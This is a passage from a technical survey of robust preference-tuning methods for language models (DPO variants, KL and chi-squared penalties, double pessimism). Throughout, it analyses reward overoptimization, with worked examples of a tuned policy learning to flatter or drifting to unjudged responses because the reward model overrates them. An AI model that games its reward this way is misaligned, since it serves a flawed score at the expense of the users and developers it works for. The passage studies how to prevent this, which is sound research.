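Zhu, Liu and colleagues address another source of mismatch, datasets that mix responses people chose with text from other language models. Their method, DoRA, trains a small classifier to recognize responses of the preferred kind, uses it to compute a factor $h$ for each record, and minimizes $\lambda\log\mathbb E[e^{h\ell/\lambda}]$. This is the KLDPO loss with less influence for records that look unlike the target, which is meant to keep mislabeled records from dominating training.

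An experiment with Mistral-7B on HH suggests that this danger is real. The researchers added parts of DoRA to LIRE, a method that learns from lists of responses. LIRE alone won 72.8% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses. Adding only the KL worst case lowered this to 65.0%, while adding only the classifier's factor raised it to 80.8% and adding both raised it to 84.0%. With two other base methods, the worst case alone made little difference. But the classifier learns from the same chosen and rejected labels as the policy, so it can't show that future users would choose differently.

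### Whether these methods curb overoptimization

Sahu and Wells equate overoptimization with distribution shift. They argue that DPO's implicit reward can fit the training preferences too closely and so give the policy the wrong signal on new prompts. A policy trained for nearby distributions, they argue, should depend less on quirks of the training preferences. Xu and colleagues distinguish changes among users from the mismatch between a tuned policy and the policy that produced the data, and they leave reward hacking to future work.

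The more cautious position fits the mathematics better. In the earlier three-response example, a policy that splits its probability between the two judged responses has a margin of zero, and so does one that gives 98% to $y_3$, which nobody judged. Every loss here that depends only on the margins of recorded pairs, including rDPO, Dr. DPO, KLDPO, DPO-PRO and TPO's limit on votes, is therefore the same for both policies. The gradient penalties could differ between the two policies, but nothing in them favors the judged responses. TPO's uncertainty set explicitly leaves the responses unchanged.

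DRO-REBEL is a partial exception because it samples from the current policy, so it would soon generate $y_3$ and score it with the reward function. That helps if the score is accurate. But if the reward function overrates $y_3$, the regression will raise the probability of $y_3$, and taking the worst case over records doesn't correct the score.

A robust loss could still slow overoptimization by limiting the margins. TPO's limit of 2.9 at $\rho=0.05$ is loose, because the margin is $\beta$ times a difference of log-ratios. With $\beta=0.1$, tuning can still multiply the odds between two responses by about six trillion. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO ended about as far from the reference policy as DPO, with a KL of 7.96 compared with 8.32.

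The best hint of a benefit comes from Xu and colleagues' largest model. Its instruction-following score under DPO fell from 62 after two epochs to 53 after four, while under KLDPO it scored between 72 and 75 after two. This is consistent with KLDPO doing less damage, but KLDPO's score after longer training would be more informative, as would a plot of gold reward against KL for both methods.

Wu and colleagues argue that DPO is already robust to poor text in the data used to build the reference policy. Because DPO searches for a better policy within a KL ball around that reference, they recommend a smaller $\beta$, and thus a larger ball, when the reference is worse. On movie reviews, $\beta=0.01$ beat $\beta=0.1$ when the reference was trained entirely on poor text. But the search is optimistic, because DPO maximizes the reward over this ball, and a smaller $\beta$ also weakens the main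 restraint on overoptimization.

### Choosing the radius

The theory behind WDPO assumes a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. This suits sampling error, which shrinks at the same rate, but the difference between two populations doesn't shrink as one of them provides more preference data. In practice, researchers tune the radius. Xu and colleagues used values of 50 to 100 for WDPO on GPT-2 and 0.005 to 0.01 on Llama, so a good setting for one model is a poor guide to the setting for another. For KLDPO, they set $\tau$ as low as 0.005. At that setting, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the pair with the highest loss in a batch can get nearly all of it.

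Votes from the original raters can help tune protection against random errors, but tuning for a different population requires votes from that population. A developer could show 400 pairs to both groups to estimate how often their majorities agree, with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. If the raters choose flattery 90% of the time and the users 80%, a DPO-PRO radius of 0.11 covers the difference. If the users choose it only 10% of the time, the radius would have to be 7.1, but the method would stop learning any preference about flattery at a much smaller radius. In that case, training on the users' votes would be better.

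A radius suits drift better, because drift may be gradual. If the share of users who prefer flattery moves by at most two points a month and the developer retrains every six months, an allowance of 12 points would be enough. It would reduce a 90% share to 78% and the gap to 1.27. None of the experiments described here measured how quickly preferences change. A developer could measure this by showing the same pairs to new users every few months.

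### When groups disagree

The 74% share from the start of this section shows whose preferences each method serves. The table assumes many votes on the cover-letter pair, a KL coefficient of 1 and a reference policy that flatters 10% of the time.

| Method | Fitted gap | Flattery after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO, error rate 0.2 | 2.20 | 50% |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=2$ | 2.09 | 47% |
| DPO | 1.05 | 24% |
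| cDPO, error rate 0.2 | 0.59 | 17% |
| KLDPO, $\tau=1$ | 0.52 | 16% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.41 | 14% |
| TPO's limit on votes, $\rho=0.2$ | 0.37 | 14% |

rDPO gives the right answer if the dissenting votes were accidents, in which case the methods below DPO in the table are more conservative than necessary. But if the votes came from a minority that wants candor, rDPO treats that minority's preferences as errors, and Dr. DPO nearly does the same.

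The more cautious methods don't fit the minority's preferences either. Tuning on the minority's votes alone would reduce flattery to about 1%, but more caution only moves the policy back toward the reference rate of 10%. Minimizing the loss of the worse-off group also ends at 10%, because two groups with exactly opposite preferences have equal losses when the gap is zero. If the reference policy had flattered 60% of the time, the same caution would have favored the majority. When groups want opposite things, who benefits depends on how the untuned model behaves, unless the model can find out which kind of reply a user wants.

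## Where the two kinds of caution are the same mathematics

Several robust preference losses act roughly like a stronger KL penalty, because a penalty on the policy and an adversary who changes the reward can be the same objective written in two ways. The inequality that limits how much a reward error can grow under tuning also gives the worst case over a ball of prompt distributions. But each equivalence holds only under certain conditions, and ignoring them makes it easy to credit a method with protection it doesn't provide.

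### A policy penalty as an adversary

Take one prompt and one policy $\pi$, and let an imagined adversary subtract an amount $\Delta(y)$ from the score of each response. A negative $\Delta$ raises the score. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ corresponds to an adversary who may choose any $\Delta$ satisfying

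$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\le 1.$$

Large cuts use up this allowance quickly because of the exponential, and the adversary has to make room for any cut by raising other scores. For every permitted $\Delta$,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{\pi}\right]\le\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\le 0.$$

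The first inequality holds because the average of a log is never more than the log of the average. So the adversary can take at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ off the policy's value. The choice $\Delta=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ takes exactly that much and just satisfies the constraint, which gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\min_{\Delta}\;\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-\Delta].$$

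This holds for each policy separately, so it doesn't depend on whether a neural network can represent the best one.

In the cover-letter example with $\beta=1$, tuning raises flattery from 10% to 50%. The adversary's best move is to subtract 1.61 from the flattering reply's score and add 0.59 to the candid one's. Both replies then score 0.59, which is also the value of the regularized objective. Brekelmans and colleagues call this *indifference*, meaning that at the optimum every response the policy uses has the same score after the adversary's changes. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, had already derived the KL case for a single decision, such as a chatbot's answer to one prompt.

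*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a much more general version for any objective that is concave and upper semicontinuous (a mild continuity condition) in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action. This includes objectives with a chi-squared penalty. The result doesn't directly cover early stopping, because early stopping adds no penalty to the objective. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the correspondence to objectives that account for reward shaping (extra reward terms that guide training).

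Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularized policy is optimal for the adversary's reward even without the penalty. This result is weaker than it sounds, because that reward gives both replies the same score, 0.59, so always flattering and never flattering are optimal too.

The size of the guarantee also depends on how one writes the penalty. An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely, leads to the same policy as a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, since the two differ only by a constant. But Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the worst-case adversary for the entropy bonus never lowers a reward, so writing the penalty this way guarantees robustness only to reward increases. They also obtain a larger uncertainty set for the KL penalty than earlier work had, with no change to the algorithm.

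### What a KL penalty leaves uncovered

If a KL penalty is already protection against a worst-case reward, why does overoptimization happen under it? The guarantee covers only errors that satisfy the adversary's constraint, and real errors need not. Let $r$ be the true reward. Setting $\Delta=\hat r-r$ in the derivation gives a bound for any error:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{(\hat r-r)/\beta}\big].$$

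When the last term is positive, it is the part of the error that the penalty does not cover. It tends to be small for common responses. If the true reward gap for flattery is 1.2 instead of 2.2, the uncovered part is 0.16, so the bound guarantees a value of at least 0.43, and the actual value is 0.60.

In the earlier case, the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 10 points, but its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Suppose that response is worth −5 and scores 5, and every other response is worth 0 and scored correctly. With $\beta=0.1$, the KL-regularized policy gives the bad response almost every time. Its true expected reward is about −5, while its objective value is 3.6, so the uncovered part is 8.6.

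Fitting a reward to comparisons makes the average *squared* error small. The KL guarantee needs the average *exponential* of the error to be small, which is a far stronger requirement. For a chi-squared penalty, the uncovered part is at most

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\Delta)}{2\beta},$$

which is about 0.0005 in this case. It depends only on the mean and variance of the error, and fitting does control those.

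One could raise $\beta$ instead, but this also blocks useful changes. The table compares that bad response with a good one on a different prompt. The good response has a reference probability of 10%, and the reward model correctly scores it 1 point above the alternatives.

| Penalty | Good response after tuning | Bad response after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL, $\beta=0.1$ | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
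| KL, $\beta=0.5$ | 45% | 2.2% |
| Chi-squared, $\beta=0.1$ | 100% | 0.005% |

The bound also gives another explanation for the result of Kwa and colleagues on heavy-tailed errors. For such errors the average of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so no KL coefficient is large enough to bring them within the adversary's constraint. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward would prevent the extreme failure they describe, but it wouldn't prevent the failure in the table, where no score has to exceed 5.

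### The worst case over a small chi-squared ball

The other equivalence starts from the robust side, with an adversary who reweights examples. Suppose $n$ examples have losses $\ell_i$ with mean $\bar\ell$ and variance $s^2$. The adversary gives example $i$ a weight of $w_i/n$, where the $w_i$ average one and half the average of $(w_i-1)^2$ is at most $\rho$. That is a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$. The weighted loss is

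$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\frac1n\sum_i(w_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\;\le\;\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho\,s^2},$$

by Cauchy–Schwarz. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show when the two sides are equal. The adversary has to set $w_i=1+\sqrt{2\rho}\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/s$, which is possible only if none of these weights is negative.

The earlier batch had losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.4, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.46. Up to a radius of about 0.51, the worst case is exactly the mean plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. Beyond that, the easiest example's weight is already zero and can't be reduced further, so the formula overestimates the worst case. At a radius of 1.5, all the weight is on the hardest example, so the worst case is 1.40, while the formula gives 1.44.

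Past the limit, the numerical discrepancy is small, but a developer who penalized the standard deviation directly could improve the objective by making the easiest example harder, since that would narrow the spread. The worst-case objective can't be improved this way, because its weights can't be negative. Duchi and Namkoong also point out that the worst-case objective stays convex whenever the loss is convex, while a variance penalty often doesn't. This advantage matters less for language models, whose training losses aren't convex.

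Duchi and Namkoong's radius shrinks as the dataset grows. With 10,000 examples and a radius of 3/10,000, the worst case adds 0.0245 standard deviations to the mean loss, or 2.45 standard errors. The robust loss then works as a confidence bound, since they show that, with high probability, the true loss *on the same distribution* is at most slightly above it. This is conservatism by the definitions used here, because it marks down a model according to how uncertain its estimated performance is. With a fixed radius of 0.2, the same formula protects against a change in the mix of prompts, and collecting more of the old prompts gives no reason to reduce the radius.

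### One inequality for responses and prompts

Cauchy–Schwarz also gave the coverage bound, which limits the reward error after tuning. Put side by side, the two results are the same statement. For any distributions $p$ and $q$ and any quantity $g$,

$$\big|\mathbb E_p[g]-\mathbb E_q[g]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}(p\,\|\,q)}\;\times\;\mathrm{sd}_q(g),$$

where $\mathrm{sd}_q(g)$ is the standard deviation of $g$ under $q$. Because $2D_{\chi^2}$ is the coverage coefficient minus one, this is a slightly sharper version of the bound that Huang and colleagues use.

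| | Responses | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | the reference policy | the training mix |
| $p$ | the tuned policy | the mix in use |
| $g$ | the reward error on a response | the policy's loss on a prompt |
| Who chooses $p$ | the learner | the environment |
| What the learner can shrink | the distance, by staying near the reference policy | the spread, by evening out losses |

The deployment on the job seekers' site, judged by the training raters' standards, shows how much the last two rows matter. On cover-letter prompts, the reward error has a standard deviation of 0.3 under the reference policy. Raising flattery from 10% to 50% gives a distance factor of 1.33, so the error grows by 0.40 on those prompts, or 0.20 over all training prompts. For the change of prompts, the tuned policy earns 2 on coding and 0.6 on cover letters, a standard deviation of 0.7. Moving from an even mix to cover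 letters alone gives a distance factor of 1, and the loss is 0.70. (The inequality is exact here because there are only two replies and two kinds of prompt.)

Staying close to the reference policy reduces the 0.20 loss but increases the 0.70 loss. Returning to it entirely would bring the first to zero and the second to 0.94, the untuned model's loss in the earlier table.

When responses shift, the learner also has some influence over the other factor, because more votes shrink the reward error and therefore its spread. But the learner can't change which prompts people send, so there it can only even out the losses. As shown earlier, robust training can do this only where improving on some prompts means doing worse on others. Another drawback is that at a chi-squared radius of 0.5, the adversary in this example can move all the weight to cover letters, so the worst case no longer depends on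 how good the coding answers are, as long as coding remains the easier kind of prompt.

### From vote shares to reward margins

Methods that guard against changed preferences usually let the adversary alter vote shares. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is equivalent to altering rewards. If a share $q$ of raters prefer one response to another, the reward margin between the two responses is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Raising the share from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the margin from 0.85 to 2.20.

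Raising a share by one percentage point changes the margin by 0.04 at an even split, but by 0.90 when the share goes from 98.3% to 99.3%. An adversary who may move every share by the same number of points can therefore change the margin only a little when the split is close, but a lot when it is near-unanimous. The exponential factor in the guarantee of Huang and colleagues comes from the same steepness near unanimity.

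This correspondence also requires that any preferences the adversary can choose fit some reward function. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. Bradley–Terry then implies that about 84% prefer A to C. If the adversary may change that last share to 50% and leave the other two alone, no reward function fits the result. Sets that let each pair vary independently therefore include preferences that no reward function can produce.

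Whether robustness to changed votes is also reward conservatism depends on which responses the adversary can affect. Suppose we compare every reply the policy might give with one fixed candid reply, and let the adversary lower each reply's share of the votes as far as the data plausibly allow. The resulting margins are the lower confidence bounds used in offline reinforcement learning, computed here from votes. Flattery won 162 of 180 comparisons, so the 95% lower limit on its share is about 86%, and its lowest plausible margin is about 1.8. A reply in verse won all three of its comparisons, but its lower limit is only 37%, which gives a margin of −0.5. A reply that nobody compared has a lower limit of zero, so its margin has no lower bound. These bounds rank flattery well above verse and rule out the uncompared reply.

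KLDPO, DPO-PRO and TPO's limit on votes all restrict the adversary to pairs in the dataset. The unknown reply appears in no pair, so the adversary cannot penalize it, and the policy can move probability to it without increasing the loss, as in the three-response example. The restriction turns a strong form of pessimism into a way of shrinking margins between familiar responses.

Shrinking the margins can have the same effect as using a larger KL coefficient. In the idealized case worked out earlier, KLDPO divides the DPO margin by $1+1/\tau$. That margin is $\beta$ times a difference of log-ratios, so DPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $1+1/\tau$ changes the log-ratios by exactly the same amount. With $\tau=1$, KLDPO is DPO with $\beta$ doubled. A comparison of the two at equal $\beta$ may therefore measure little more than the benefit of a stronger penalty. In real training, with few votes per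 pair and shared parameters, the two methods will differ, but DPO with a tuned $\beta$ is still the baseline to look for.

### What may the adversary change?

A method's name is a poor guide to the kind of caution it applies, as the reward adversaries of Wang and colleagues and Hahami and colleagues showed. The choice of distance is not decisive either. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes some Wasserstein-type distances that keep a policy near the one that generated its data, and others that define a worst case over how the environment behaves. The kind of entry that Dong (2026) gives for distributionally robust DPO in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* is more useful because it lists what each side chooses: the policy's parameters and the distribution of preference data. This identifies what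 the adversary controls, though not which responses it can reach.

What a method's adversary can do is a better guide to which failure the method prevents than the label "distributionally robust". A method can be expected to limit overoptimization if its adversary changes scores and the most the adversary can subtract from a policy's value grows as the policy shifts toward responses that are rare or absent in the data. If the adversary changes only the mix of prompts, the method is for prompt shift. If it changes only the preference labels on recorded pairs, the method may help with noisy or changed preferences about familiar responses.

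| Method | What the adversary may change | Does its reach grow on unfamiliar responses? |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | the score of any response | yes, but only with the log of the probability ratio |
| χPO | the score of any response | yes, in proportion to the ratio |
| Reward ensemble, minimum rule | scores, within the range of the members | only where the members disagree more |
| Mandal and colleagues, policy tuning | the mix of prompts | no |
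| KLDPO | the weights of recorded comparisons | no |
| DPO-PRO | vote shares on recorded pairs | no |

The second question matters even when the adversary does change scores. If the reward ball of Wang and colleagues allows every score to fall by its radius $\delta$, the adversary lowers them all and the best policy stays the same. (In the cover-letter example, a set of rewards can remove the incentive to flatter only if the candid reply's score stays fixed.) If $\delta$ instead limits the *sum* of the changes, the adversary applies the whole change to the policy's most frequent response. A policy that always gives the reference policy's most common reply then loses $\delta$, and so does one that always gives a one-in-a-million reply, although the data contain far more information about the common reply. Wang and colleagues optimize worst-case regret instead of worst-case value, but their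 adversary chooses rewards from the same ball. They recognize that the reward error depends on where the policy moves, and one version of their algorithm uses the policy's KL drift to set $\delta$ during training. The size of the ball then depends on how far the policy has moved, but not on how much information the data contain about each response.

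## Where they differ: a worked example and a method that uses both

Conservatism and prompt robustness can lead a developer to different policies on the same data, and sometimes the developer needs both. Suppose a model has to answer every prompt in the same style, either short, long or flattering. In training, 90% of prompts ask for an explanation (type A) and 10% ask for a quick fact (type B). Long answers suit type A but annoy people who send type B.

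| Style | True reward on A | True reward on B | Learned reward on A | Learned reward on B | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Long | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Flattery | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The learned reward scores short and long answers correctly. Flattering answers are rare in the data, so their score is uncertain, and it is far too high. A conservative developer subtracts twice the uncertainty from each score. A developer worried about the prompt mix scores each style under the worst mix in which type B makes up between 10% and 70% of prompts. The next table shows each style's score under each rule and the true value of the winning style.

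| Rule | Short | Long | Flattery | Choice | True value, 10% B | True value, 70% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward alone | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.00 | flattery | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Conservatism | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.00 | long | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Worst prompt mix | 0.60 | 0.38 | 1.00 | flattery | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.00 | short | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Only the combination of the two methods picks short answers. Conservatism alone finds the best style for the training mix, but that style loses about half its value if type B prompts come to dominate. Optimizing for the worst prompt mix alone doesn't guard against flattery, because flattery's inflated score is the same on both types and no mix can lower it.

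Choosing short answers instead of long ones loses 0.14 if the mix stays the same and gains 0.22 if type B rises to 70%. If those are the only two possibilities, the combination is better on average when the chance of the rise is above 39%. Long answers are the better choice until type B exceeds a third of prompts, so a developer who guarded only against a rise to 30% would still have chosen long answers and lost nothing.

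The two kinds of caution can also interfere with each other. Suppose the developer subtracts only 0.7 times the uncertainty. Conservatism alone still picks long answers, which score 0.71 against 0.65 for flattery. Also scoring on the worst prompt mix lowers long answers to 0.35 but leaves short answers at 0.57 and flattery at 0.65, so flattery wins. The true value on the training mix then falls from 0.74 to 0.10. To rule out flattery, the multiplier on the uncertainty must exceed 0.58 without the worst mix and 0.89 with it, so anyone who adds prompt robustness to a conservative method should check the penalty again.

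### Two changes to the example

Now suppose the developer measures uncertainty with an ensemble whose members all overrate flattery. They agree on a score of 1.0, so the measured uncertainty is 0.05, and the conservative score is 0.90 on any mix. Flattery wins under all four rules. A larger multiplier doesn't help, since it lowers the scores of all three styles equally.

If the model can use a different style for each type of prompt, then under the original uncertainties, conservatism alone picks long answers for type A and short ones for type B. The true value of these choices is 0.78 on the training mix and 0.66 with 70% type B. On both mixes, this beats using any one style for all prompts. Also optimizing for the worst prompt mix doesn't change the choices, because the model no longer has to trade one type off against the other. Without conservatism, the model would choose flattering answers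 for both types.

### Double pessimism

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have studied the combination more generally. Their usual example is a robot that learns from records made in a simulator. The records cover only some situations, so the robot's model of the simulator is uncertain, and the real world also differs from the simulator. *Robust offline reinforcement learning* tries to handle both problems with a fixed dataset.

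An early paper on this, *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022), warned against simply joining the existing techniques. The usual penalty accounts for how the new policy changes the situations the robot meets, but a changed environment changes them too. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave a general method, which takes one worst case inside another:

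$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{P\in\widehat{\mathcal P}}\;\min_{\tilde P\in\Phi(P)}\;V^{\pi}(\tilde P).$$

Here $P$ is a transition model, which gives the probability of each next situation after an action, and $V^\pi(\tilde P)$ is policy $\pi$'s average total reward in environment $\tilde P$. The confidence set $\widehat{\mathcal P}$ contains the models that fit the records about as well as the maximum-likelihood model does. The robust set $\Phi(P)$ contains the environments within a chosen distance of $P$. More records shrink $\widehat{\mathcal P}$, but not $\Phi(P)$.

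The guarantee rests on the same argument as the one for lower confidence bounds. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the best worst-case value around the *true* model. If the confidence set contains that model, $\hat J$ never overstates a policy's worst-case value, so the policy that maximizes $\hat J$ falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most the amount by which $\hat J$ undervalues $\pi^*$. To bound that amount, Blanchet and colleagues need the records to cover the situations that $\pi^*$ would reach in every environment in the robust set. Their condition is that

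$$C=\max_{h}\;\max_{P\in\Phi(P^*)}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_h}\left[\left(\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{P,h}(s,a)}{d_h(s,a)}\right)^2\right]$$

is finite, where $P^*$ is the true model, $d_h$ is how often situation $s$ and action $a$ occur together at step $h$ in the records, and $d^{\pi^*}_{P,h}$ is how often they would occur under $\pi^*$ in environment $P$. This is the coverage coefficient from earlier, taken over the worst environment. If the robust set includes slippery floors, the records need some situations in which the robot has slid off course, even if the simulated floor was dry.

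The shortfall is then at most $\sqrt C$ times the model's prediction error, added up over the steps, and it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ recorded runs. The bound also grows with the square of the number of steps when the distance is total variation, whereas with KL it grows exponentially in the number of steps and in inverse proportion to the radius. The inverse dependence on the radius must come from the method of proof, because at radius zero the problem is ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

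A single worst case is enough if the environment won't change. *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds a set of statistically plausible transition models and optimizes against the worst of them, so its pessimism comes from robust optimization. Conversely, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) rewrites several well-known conservative algorithms as robust ones, using an uncertainty set with an artificial dead-end state that never occurs in the data.

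Two worst cases over the same distribution can also be combined into one. In total variation, moving a distribution by up to $\varepsilon$ and then by up to $\rho$ reaches exactly the distributions within $\varepsilon+\rho$ of the original. If a developer estimates the share of type B from 1,000 prompts, two standard errors are about 2 percentage points, which is negligible next to an allowance of 60. The two worst cases in the three-style example can't be combined this way because one is over rewards and the other over prompts.

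### What carries over to preference data

Blanchet and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward and estimates only the transitions. In preference tuning of a chatbot, however, the reward is uncertain and a single answer involves no transitions. The nested worst cases carry over, but the theorem doesn't apply directly.

Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, come much closer with a one-step version. Each record contains a context, an action and a numerical reward. For each context-action pair, they estimate the lowest average reward within a Wasserstein-type ball around the recorded rewards, then subtract a margin that shrinks with the number of records. They then evaluate each policy on the worst nearby mix of contexts. In preference-tuning terms, the margin guards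 against reward error, the ball around the rewards against preference shift, and the worst-case mix of contexts against prompt shift.

Their bound on the shortfall is proportional to $C_{\mathrm{rob}}/\sqrt n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, with

$$C_{\mathrm{rob}}=\max_{P}\;\sum_x\frac{P(x)}{\sqrt{P_0(x)}}\sum_a\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\sqrt{\pi_0(a\mid x)}}.$$

$P_0$ is the training mix, $P$ ranges over the nearby mixes, and $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the records. In the three-style example, suppose half the recorded answers to each type are short. The coefficient for always answering briefly is 1.8 on the training mix and 3.6 when type B can reach 70%, so the second case needs four times as much data for the same bound.

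Luong and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, although the constants in their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 1,500. They also assume that every context appears in the training data, because their adversary can move a little weight to any context. The data need only cover the actions that the best robust policy uses. For language models, where almost every prompt is new, a developer would have to group prompts into a manageable number of types for the theorem to be useful.

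When the policy can choose separately for each context, their method picks the action with the highest penalized reward, whatever the mix, as in the second variation above. Their test on a stroke trial therefore capped overall heparin use. The policy chose among six combinations of aspirin and heparin for four types of patient, and giving heparin to one type left less for the others. In four countries held out from training, an estimated 43.4% of patients would have been alive and independent after six months with the method, compared with 36.3% when both radii were set to zero. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 11.5 points. This is decent evidence that robustness can add something to pessimism, but because both radii were set to zero together, the comparison can't show whether the protection against different patients or against different outcomes helped.

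Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, which is a problem for the combined rule as it is for Mandal and colleagues' method. Adding 0.5 to the reward of every style on type B would leave the votes just as likely, but the combined rule would switch to long answers, by 0.63 to 0.55.

Reward error and prompt shift also compound. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* bounds the reward error in deployment by the root-mean-square error in training times two factors, one for the change of prompts and one for the change of policy. Raising type B from 10% to 70% of prompts gives a prompt factor of 2.2. If flattery makes up 0.5% of the recorded answers, a policy that always flatters has a policy factor of 14, so the bound is about 32 times the training error. Because of the prompt factor, a penalty that was just large enough on the training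 prompts may be less than half of what the new mix requires. The actual error could grow much less than the bound allows.

These coverage conditions are unlikely to hold for real language models. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) concludes that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios". It cites an earlier training run in which the tuned policy's probability for a response was, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times the original policy's. Many small changes in wording can produce a ratio this large for a whole response, since making each of 250 tokens about 10% more probable has the same effect. Measuring coverage on features of the response, as Zhu and colleagues do, may therefore be more useful.

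Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, combine two worst cases directly on comparison data, with groups of people in place of prompt types. Each comparison is labeled with the person or group it came from, which the paper calls a party. For each policy, one version of the method finds the lowest value consistent with the data for each party, then scores the policy by the lowest of these values. Suppose half the population gives answers X, Y and Z rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled votes are tied, so a single reward model can't identify Y as the compromise. With the labels, the method can pick Y, which is worth 0.5 to everyone.

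Taking a second worst case, over parties, doesn't slow learning here. If no party's estimated value is off by more than 0.05, the lowest of those values isn't either. Zhong and colleagues prove the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate for the worst-off party as for the average, but they assume that each party's reward is linear in known features, that the data cover the best policy for every party, and that a fixed convention sets the zero point of the rewards.

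### When two worst cases are too cautious

Stacking assumes that everything goes wrong at once. Suppose reward error and a changed prompt mix each cause a random loss, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Guarding against each at the 95% level means allowing 1.645 twice, or 3.29 in total. If the losses are independent, an allowance of 2.33 is enough for 95% protection against their sum, and 3.29 gives 99%. If they always rise and fall together, 95% protection requires the full 3.29. Reward models tend to be less accurate on unfamiliar prompts, so the right allowance is probably between 2.33 and 3.29.

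The first worst case can be too cautious even on its own. Suppose a policy's value is the average over 100 equally common types of prompt, and each type's reward estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. Lower bounds that hold for all 100 types at once, with 95% confidence, have to subtract about 0.33 from each estimate, and therefore from the average. But the average has a standard error of only 0.01, so subtracting 0.02 from each policy's average would be enough even when comparing three policies. Petrik and Russell (2019) make this objection to robust reinforcement learning in general in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. They argue that sets built as confidence regions lead to overly conservative policies, and their Bayesian method chooses the size and position of the set to get better policies with the same guarantee.

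The two worst cases can also combine to favor the group with the least data. Suppose a policy's estimated value is 0.6 ± 0.3 for one group of users and 0.5 ± 0.05 for another. The lower bounds are 0.30 and 0.45, so the method treats the first group as worse off, although it is probably better off. The method will then give up value for the second group to raise the first group's bound. Collecting a few hundred more votes from the first group would be a better remedy.

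Whether conservatism is justified depends on what the data cover. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that has to pick one of several options after a fixed number of observations of each. It proves that three ways of ranking the options (by a lower bound, the plain estimate or an upper bound) all give nearly the best possible worst-case loss. The lower bound does well when the data cover a good option, and the upper bound does well when they cover all the bad ones, since the learner then knows what to avoid.

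Xiao and colleagues still find a reason to prefer pessimism. If a random five of ten options have plenty of data, choosing by the lower bound has a better guarantee than choosing by the upper bound at least 99.6% of the time, though this compares guarantees rather than actual losses. Preference data probably favor pessimism further, because the common responses come from a model that already writes reasonable answers. The theory in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) has the same limit, since a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well, but not necessarily with the best one. If flattery had really been worth 1.0 in the three-style example, conservatism would have lost 0.26 on the training mix, and the combination would have lost 0.40.

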